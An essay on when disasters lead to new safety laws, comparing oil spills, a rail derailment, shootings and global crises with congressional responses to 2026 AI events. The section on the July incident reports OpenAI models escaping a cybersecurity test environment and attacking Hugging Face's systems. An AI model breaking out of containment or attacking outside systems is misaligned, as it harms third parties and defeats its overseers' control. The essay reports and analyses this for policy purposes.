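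### Two oil spills

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had already spent fourteen years trying to pass a general law on oil spills. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) recounts the attempts from the point of view of the House committee chairman who led many of them. His committee had approved a bill in every Congress since 1975, and the House had passed a bill in five of them. The bills would have made spillers pay for cleanup and damage up to a limit and required the oil industry to finance a fund to cover the rest.

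The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the federal law should override state laws. A single national system would have been simpler for shippers and insurers, but coastal states wanted to keep their own funds and stricter liability rules. The House usually favored overriding at least some state laws, and the Senate resisted.

Large spills during those years did not end the deadlock. The Argo Merchant leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976. The House passed a bill nine months later, but the Senate passed its version only ten days before the session ended. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off the coast of France, and in 1979 a well in Mexican waters began a leak that released at least 125 million gallons. By 1980 the oil bill was part of the negotiations over what became Superfund. Love Canal had made chemical waste the more urgent subject,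 so negotiators dropped the oil provisions to finish the rest. The Reagan administration then opposed an oil spill law until 1984.

Jones introduced his latest version of the bill eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, according to the timeline in NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. On June 23 and 24, 1989, three more vessels spilled oil, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the law's unanimous passage to public concern about these spills and the one in Alaska.

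The House also gave way on state law. In June, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to override state liability rules, but in November the full House voted to let states keep them (Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*). It then passed the bill 375 to 5. President Bush signed the final version on August 18, 1990, 512 days after the spill. U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) limited spillers' liability and set up a compensation fund, as the earlier bills would have. It also required companies to plan for spills and gradually replace single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones.

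The spill came at a good time for supporters of the bill. George Mitchell of Maine, who had sponsored a Senate bill that left state laws in place, had become majority leader two months earlier. In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill* (Mulkern 2010), people who worked on the 1990 act said that Bush wanted environmental achievements for his re-election campaign and that the oil industry supported the final bill. In return, the industry got a $75 million limit on damages from an offshore rig. One person who worked on the act recalled that Bush had threatened to veto it unless it capped liability.

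That cap became a central point of dispute after the next great spill. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well leaked an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil over nearly three months. In July, the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have tightened drilling rules and removed the cap. Senate leaders postponed a vote on their own bill until September and never held it. In November, Republicans won control of the House.

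Congress passed the Restore Act in 2012, which sends 80 percent of the penalties from the BP spill to a fund for restoring the Gulf. Congress agreed much more easily on how to spend BP's money than on how companies should drill. In 2013, it had still passed no law to make drilling safer, and former members of the commission that investigated the spill gave it a D+ (gCaptain's *Panel Report Card*). A scientist quoted in Claims Journal (2023) said that many recommendations had still not taken effect, especially changes to the main oil spill law.

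The people Mulkern interviewed in 2010 already saw several differences from 1989. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, and some Democrats from oil-producing states opposed unlimited liability, arguing that only the largest companies could afford to drill without a cap. An election was approaching, whereas Congress had been able to take its time in 1989. Republicans also seemed to see less political risk in siding with oil companies.

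Public attention faded quickly after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In a Gallup poll a month after the explosion, Americans ranked the environment above energy production by 16 points. By the following March, they ranked energy production higher by nine points. Congress held 13 hearings on offshore regulation in 2010, more than in the previous twenty years combined, and three in 2012. Carrigan did not make the same counts for 1989, when attention may have faded too. But new spills in 1989 and 1990 kept bringing the subject back, and nothing similar happened after Deepwater Horizon.

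The government made most of its changes without Congress. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the agency that had leased drilling sites, collected revenue from them and regulated their safety. Carrigan found that the breakup had little effect on how the staff worked together. Earlier proposals to reorganize the agency had aimed to improve revenue collection and would have combined its functions more closely.

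Carrigan sees some value in such symbolic reforms because they satisfy the demand for action without committing the country to policies that voters may soon reject. This makes sense if people judge the risk better once they are calmer, but drilling had not become safer just because people had stopped thinking about it.

The department's safety rules were more substantial. In 2016, it issued well-control standards, which the first Trump administration relaxed. The investigating commission had asked Congress to put both the standards and the reorganization into law so they would be harder to undo (Richards, 2020, *‘We are much less safe.’ 4 lessons from Deepwater Horizon*). In July 2026, the interior secretary signed an order reuniting the offshore leasing and safety bureaus (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

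### A derailment in Ohio

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars left the track, some carrying hazardous chemicals. Three days later, officials feared that tank cars full of vinyl chloride would explode, so crews released the contents and burned them, which sent a black cloud over the town. Nobody died, but about 2,000 people had to leave their homes. The NTSB traced the derailment to an overheated wheel bearing that trackside detectors had not caught in time. It later concluded that the burn had been unnecessary.

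Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J.D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act less than a month after the derailment. It would have set standards for the detectors, required at least two crew members on most freight trains, raised fines, and retired older tank cars sooner. President Biden supported it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 16 to 11 in May 2023, but only two Republicans voted in favor. Supporters would have needed 60 votes in the full Senate, and leaders never brought the bill to the floor.

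Railroads objected most strongly to the minimum crew size, pointing out that the train at East Palestine had three people on board. Like the 1,500-hour rule for pilots, the minimum was an old demand, in this case from unions, with only a weak connection to the accident. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration issued its own rule on crew size, which it had proposed before the derailment.

In the House, the chairman of the transportation committee wanted to wait for the NTSB's final report, which the Board adopted in June 2024. By then, the presidential campaign was well under way. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025, 700 days after the derailment, so any later version had to start again in committee. It also lost its main sponsors, because Brown had been defeated and Vance was about to become vice president.

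### School shootings

School shootings usually attract attention, and specific proposals on guns have existed for decades. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 senators voted to extend background checks to more gun sales, but the proposal needed 60 votes.

The May 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, contributed to a federal law. A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers, ten days after a racist attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act within five weeks of the Uvalde shooting. The law added checks on gun buyers under 21 and funded mental health services and state programs. It was the most significant federal gun law in nearly thirty years, but its sponsors left out most of what gun control groups wanted.

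Mass shootings can also lead to looser laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in 2020 that state legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that relaxed gun restrictions roughly doubled. There was no clear increase in laws that tightened them. When people disagree about whether guns endanger or protect people, more attention helps whichever side already holds a majority in the legislature.

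In Britain, by contrast, Parliament banned most handguns within a year of the March 1996 shooting at Dunblane in Scotland, where a man killed 16 children and their teacher. Few people in Britain owned handguns, and neither main party defended gun ownership as Republicans do in the United States.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares these cases with three accidents in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. Filling it in requires some judgment, and anyone who does so already knows how each case ended.

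| Case | Proposal ready | Cause agreed | Clear culprit | Industry | Regulator could act alone | Further events | New safety statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly supportive | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | In part | Largely | Yes | Opposed | Largely | No | No |
| East Palestine | In part | Yes | Yes | Opposed | In part | Minor ones | None by January 2025 |
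| US school shootings | Yes | No | Disputed | Opposed | Hardly | Yes | Rarely |
| Colgan Air crash | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Divided | Largely | No | Yes |
| Bhopal (US response) | Yes | No | Yes | Opposed in part | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | Several | Opposed more federal control | Largely | No | No major one |

A clear cause and an obvious culprit do not determine whether a disaster changes the law. It was clear which companies were to blame for Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine, but no safety law followed. Congress passed its right-to-know law after Bhopal while people still disagreed about how water had entered the tank. Compensation from the company at fault may even reduce the pressure for a law. BP set aside $20 billion for claims within two months of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and Norfolk Southern agreed to large settlements over East Palestine in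 2024.

Having a proposal ready before a disaster helps, but it is not enough. The oil spill bill passed only after fourteen years of accidents, and proposals on guns have gone longer without passing. A ready proposal is also not always necessary. Congress tightened aircraft certification after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although no bill to do so was pending before them.

Industry's position fits the outcomes best. Opponents in these cases did not have to persuade most legislators, because a determined minority can usually block a bill in the Senate. But companies' positions also depend on what a bill contains and whether they expect to lose. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, gives the example of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists first warned of the danger in 1974, and manufacturers resisted regulation for the next ten years. In 1985, scientists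 reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By the time governments agreed to restrict the chemicals in 1987, DuPont, a leading manufacturer, expected to profit from substitutes and supported the treaty.

Existing institutions can either help or hinder legal change after a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate after Chernobyl, and the NTSB keeps old recommendations available for Congress to use. But a regulator with broad powers can make a new statute seem unnecessary, as happened after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon.

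The evidence on repeated events is weaker than some accounts suggest. *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (O'Donovan, 2017) examines when American states adopted programs to buy out flood-prone land. Its results support the usual view that a focusing event can trigger a change in policy, and an exploratory part of the study suggests that the accumulated events of the previous three years matter too. DeLeo and colleagues, however, cite it for the claim that single events tend not to open policy windows. The oil spills of 1989 and the leak at Institute, West Virginia, after Bhopal fit the pattern of accumulated events. School shootings show that repetition is not enough when the two sides interpret every event differently.

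Where a disaster happens may matter more than its size. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists "proximity" among the conditions for significant reform, meaning that people see implications for themselves because the disaster happened nearby or involved technology similar to their own. The Amoco Cadiz spilled six times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but off the coast of France rather than the United States.

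A very severe disaster might lead to less prevention. In a theoretical model of climate policy, Galanis (2026) assumes that a disaster makes people more convinced of the danger but also destroys wealth, leaving less money to reduce the risk. If the losses are large enough, governments do less than they would after a moderate disaster. The oil cases don't test this directly, though legislators from the Gulf states did worry about losing oil jobs on top of the damage to fishing and tourism.

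### Crises that cross borders

International agreements are also difficult, since no legislature can impose them on every country. Chatham House studied three global crises to see what might help governments agree on rules for AI. It chose them partly because the responses to them were so different.

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and agreed on new standards for how much capital banks must hold. Banks had failed in all the major economies at about the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act, and most of them understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. Poorer countries had to accept many of the new rules without having had much say in them.

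WannaCry was a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including computers at many British hospitals. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address that the program was checking. Britain later centralized its response to cyberattacks. But little international reform followed, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of an international body with authority over the problem.

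Covid-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, but governments mostly responded separately. They argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and gave the World Health Organization no power to enforce its advice. Member states adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement in 2025, more than five years after the first cases, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States did not take part.

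Chatham House concludes that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm fell on all the major powers in similar ways.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- Experts and officials broadly agreed on what was happening.
- A few people had the authority to act quickly.

The paper therefore predicts that comprehensive AI rules are most likely after an infrastructure or economic failure that harms every major power. Three cases cannot show which of the four conditions mattered most, particularly when one case met all of them. Covid-19 does suggest that shared harm is not enough, because every major power suffered and they still failed to cooperate closely.

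The Option Space gives a similar list of conditions, based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19. It adds that a solution must be available and that the damage must cross borders. The cross-border condition helps explain why governments signed treaties after Chernobyl but not after Three Mile Island. The overlap between the lists supports them only modestly, since both studies use Covid-19 and cover cases whose outcomes were already known.

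### Learning and merely acting

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looks for evidence that American governments learned from earthquakes and hurricanes. Experts have long agreed that governments should reduce the damage in advance, for example by restricting building on flood plains. One study he cites found that each dollar spent this way brings four dollars in benefits.

Congress gradually accepted the idea. A 1988 law set aside money for reducing future damage, but a state could get it only after a disaster. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the government spent less than 2 percent as much on this program as on general disaster relief. In 2000, Congress created a fund that communities could use before a disaster, but gave it little money.

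The emergency agency had also started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Seattle participated actively, and the program's supporters credited it when an earthquake did little damage there in 2001. The Bush administration ended the program that year. Project Impact had existed too briefly to produce firm evidence of its value, and Congress had never required it by law.

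Birkland concludes that officials had written prevention into law without changing their behavior. He attributes this to politics, because voters notice a relief check after a flood but seldom thank anyone when a flood does no damage. The Restore Act fits this pattern, since it gave the Gulf money for recovery but did not include the rules on drilling.

News coverage may contribute to the problem. Birkland analyzed *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002 and found that only 4 percent of those about a particular hurricane discussed ways to reduce future damage, compared with 16 percent for earthquakes. This is consistent with his earlier finding that earthquake policy had a stronger community of experts, who could give reporters something to write about besides the destruction.

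In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) examine ten cases involving oil, nuclear power and finance, and find responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to much tighter standards. To help governments learn, they recommend permanent expert bodies that investigate crises and propose reforms, as the NTSB does for transportation. A permanent body has trained staff before a disaster and can check years later whether anyone followed its advice. The Deepwater Horizon commission was temporary, so its former members had to grade Congress's response as private citizens. But good advice does not guarantee enough votes to pass a law. The NTSB investigated the East Palestine derailment, and no law followed.

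### The disasters that nobody studies

Scholars tend to study disasters that led to laws, which makes that outcome look more common than it is. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed because they wanted to know how it happened. They name mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change. They also note that no crisis preceded the program Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain.

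Their choice suits their question, but readers cannot use such a collection to estimate how often disasters lead to laws. The same bias can make a condition look more important than it is. Someone who studied only the successful laws would find a clear culprit behind many of them, and might not realize that Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine had clear culprits too.

The comparison here has the same weakness, even though it includes disasters that did not lead to a law, because all of them were prominent enough to be remembered. A better estimate would start with every accident above a certain size, including those unknown outside the area, and count how many led to a law. Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief came closer because it included thousands of disasters that never made the television news.

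## What lawmakers did after AI failures and warnings

Famous disasters are a biased sample, so it helps to follow a case whose outcome is still unknown, such as AI in 2026. In July a company lost control of models it was testing, and in September employees of leading AI companies warned that the technology could kill everyone. By early December Congress had several serious bills before it and had passed none. Officials had acted on some earlier harms from AI, so those cases offer a comparison.

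| Event | Harm | Official response | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi accident in San Francisco, October 2, 2023 | One person badly injured | California suspends Cruise's permits, October 24, 2023 | 22 days |
| Fake nude images of Texas students, October 2023 | Several teenage victims | Take It Down Act, May 19, 2025 | About 19 months |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 28, 2024 | One death, with similar cases later | California's companion chatbot law, October 13, 2025 | 593 days |
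| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, disclosed July 21, 2026 | One company's systems breached, nobody hurt | Voluntary accord, September 29, 2026 | 136 days without a law by December 4 |
| Warnings by AI company insiders, early September 2026 | None | The same accord | About 12 weeks without a law by December 4 |

### Harms to identifiable people

In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and several of her friends. Some of the images stayed on Snapchat for months. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement that took effect a year after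 the signing.

The House passed the act 409 to 2. Victims could describe what had happened to them, the remedy was narrow, and large platforms such as Meta supported the act. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful material to be safe, but almost nobody in Congress voted against the act for that reason. The DEFIANCE Act, a related bill that would let victims sue, has moved more slowly. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Senate passage on January 13, 2026, and no further progress as of June.

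The chatbot cases took longer to reach the public. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. Most people first heard of the case that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Seven weeks later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

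In the Cruise accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. The department already had the power to do this without a new law, and the suspension affected only Cruise.

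### The July incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The breach was serious, but Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that its immediate consequences were limited and that many people called it a warning shot. The breach met most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It was sudden, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and lawmakers learned the cause at about the same time as the public.

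Elmore had imagined a disaster in which people argue for months about whether AI was to blame. After the Hugging Face attack, the question was settled in five days, but only because OpenAI chose to answer it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Congress might have known only of an unusual cyberattack by an unknown party. State laws in California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered the attack and that companies had lobbied to weaken it.

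People agreed on what had happened but drew different lessons. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer, stressed that such test environments are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed off. Any careful company could adopt the remedy her account suggests, but Hobbhahn's question suggests that even good security may eventually fail.

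An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. OpenAI had revealed another one the day before, and Anthropic had disclosed a similar case in April. As with the helicopters near Reagan airport, outsiders had known little about a series of near misses.

Members of the House responded within two days with a bill, announced on July 23, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Given how quickly the bill appeared, staff had probably begun drafting it before the incident, but its sponsors could now cite the incident as a reason for it.

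Other proposals predated the July incident. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on testing advanced models in September 2025. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Republican and a Democrat presented a draft "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" the week Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review. By June, states were increasingly passing their own rules, six months after Trump warned them not to (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). Because interest in regulation was already growing, it is hard to tell how much the July incident added.

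Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Warnings from inside the companies

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also voiced concerns publicly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who remained at Anthropic, put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10 percent. Some company leaders called for slower development so that regulation could catch up.

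Lawmakers in Washington responded quickly. By September 10, Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill they might introduce as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Thune and Klobuchar had already taken a related bill through committee in the previous Congress. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

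Advocates of older bills also used the moment to promote them. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a bill that would require a kill switch in powerful models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, promoted their FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs act in much the same way when they think a window has opened.

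Congress had very little time to act before the House left for a six-week recess that would last until after the November election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)), but he did not intend to. Several Senate Republicans said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15 (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote.

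By September 29, 19 days after they had looked promising, the talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement between the parties and that his committee could not take up a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### What opponents of legislation said

Trump opposed new restrictions. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He found it suspicious that industry leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt them. He also argued that China would do nothing to slow its own AI, that data centers would bring enormous economic growth, and that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

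Johnson's objections were milder. He thought that fears of extinction were overstated and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. He believed companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, since "they can self-police, they can self-regulate".

The two men disagreed with the insiders about the facts, so the argument that leaders will act to save their own lives had little effect on them. Trump heard the warning from people who build the technology and treated it as a political attack.

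Cruz took the risks more seriously and objected to particular remedies. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable standards and receive new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

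Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, and Cruz refused. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". This is close to what Kuran and Sunstein would advise. However, a request for unanimous consent on a bill that did not yet have a number was unlikely to succeed whatever Cruz said, so his objection is better evidence of his views than of why no law passed.

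The dispute over state laws was a bigger obstacle, and it divided the parties more than safety did. The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which many Democrats and safety advocates could not accept. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Congress had the same kind of disagreement over oil spill laws for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez spill.

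### A voluntary accord

While Cruz and Warner debated on the Senate floor, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Trump signed an accord that day with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the main commitments are strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the results. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

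Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The companies were already taking some of the measures in it, or had promised to. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing advanced AI remained open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Democratic Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies heading for some of the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

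A federal regulator backed the nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island, but no federal agency had comparable authority over AI. Such an accord can also reduce the pressure for a law. When reporters asked about legislation, Johnson praised the accord and promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

The week before, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Like the notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl, the agreement does not restrict how countries build the technology. Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further while the United States was ahead.

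### The task force, the election and stronger bills

In the second week of October, the White House introduced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and Irwin (2026) covered it in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, published in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that generally favors stronger rules. In early December, the task force told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This set a deadline for one of the accord's promises, but no new statute made the deadline enforceable.

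In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthropic had warned about the dangers of AI more often than most of its rivals. But in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and he feared that passing it would close the policy window by removing the pressure for anything stronger.

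Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 3 elections and take over in January. Before the vote, several had begun publishing their own proposals, partly because they feared Republicans would push through a weak bill in the old Congress's last weeks. Some Republicans also favored action. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for most AI bills, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

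The stronger bills came after the election. On November 19, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline of the bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed within about two weeks. Trahan also revised her FRONTIER Act. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills.

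| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Release | Commerce secretary can block it | Needs a license in advance | Government can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Works through licensing | No |
| Distinctive provision | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Approval before every release | Leaves the most to developers |
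| Formal Republican sponsor | Celeste Maloy | None | None |

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. They see its main weakness as the 18-month delay before most of its duties would start.

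The SAFE and MONITOR bills would require much more than Congress was considering in June, so the debate has shifted toward stricter requirements even without a law. The election partly explains this, since Democrats who expect to control committees have more reason to write ambitious bills. Hashim and colleagues also credit growing political concern about AI's risks. Passage remains unlikely while Trump can veto a bill.

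### Legislatures outside Washington

As of early December, no American state appears to have enacted a binding rule in response to the July incident or the September warnings. Part of the reason is that most state legislatures finish their work by early summer. California's could pass bills until August 31, which was less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and before the September warnings. States had been passing AI laws before July, so a state law signed in the autumn would not by itself be evidence of a response.

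The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already required developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing was a coincidence, since legislators had chosen the date two years earlier without a disaster to prompt them.

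Britain has acted mainly on intimate images. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of women and children, ministers said they would bring into force an offense of creating such images without consent, which Parliament had approved the year before. The Labour government had promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it repeatedly put off a bill, and the events of 2026 do not seem to have produced an act. Much as in the United States, the government moved quickly on a harm with clear victims but delayed on a danger that lies mostly in the future.

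### High concern, low priority

Nobody seems to have counted news stories or congressional hearings on AI for these months, as Carrigan did for offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon. Polls are therefore the best measure of attention, and they suggest that attention changed less than the headlines implied.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). This was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The figure had been 36 percent in August, after the July incident and before the warnings. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so chance alone could account for the rise.

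In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of respondents at the end of September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A question about daily life may not capture fear of a catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked about that directly, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

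In the same poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, the reverse of Trump's and Johnson's priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

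People can hold such views without basing their votes on them. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported shortly before the election that voters' leading priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. The war probably also took news coverage and congressional time away from AI, much as the Olympics took news coverage away from foreign disasters in Eisensee and Strömberg's study. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither had much to gain from making it a central issue.

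Concern about AI was also spread over several problems. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and data centers became an issue in several important races. In Quinnipiac's poll, 33 percent of respondents worried more about AI agents acting on their own, as agents did in the July incident, but more than half worried more about people using AI to do harm.

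Democrats and Republicans showed signs of dividing over AI. In a poll taken from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The debate was far less hostile than the one over guns, and Republicans such as Hawley wanted mandatory testing. But nuclear power and oil drilling show how much harder it is to pass a safety law once the parties take opposite sides.

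By early December, Congress was again holding heated hearings on AI, this time about whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. Members of both parties questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lawmakers' attention was now divided between this scandal and the question of losing control of AI.

### The incident and the warnings compared

The warnings seem to have had the larger immediate effect on the Senate. House members produced a bill after the July incident, but Senate leaders showed no sign of negotiating until after Coxon resigned. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes those talks mainly to the resignation, and the wider set of proposals to concern about the cyber incidents.

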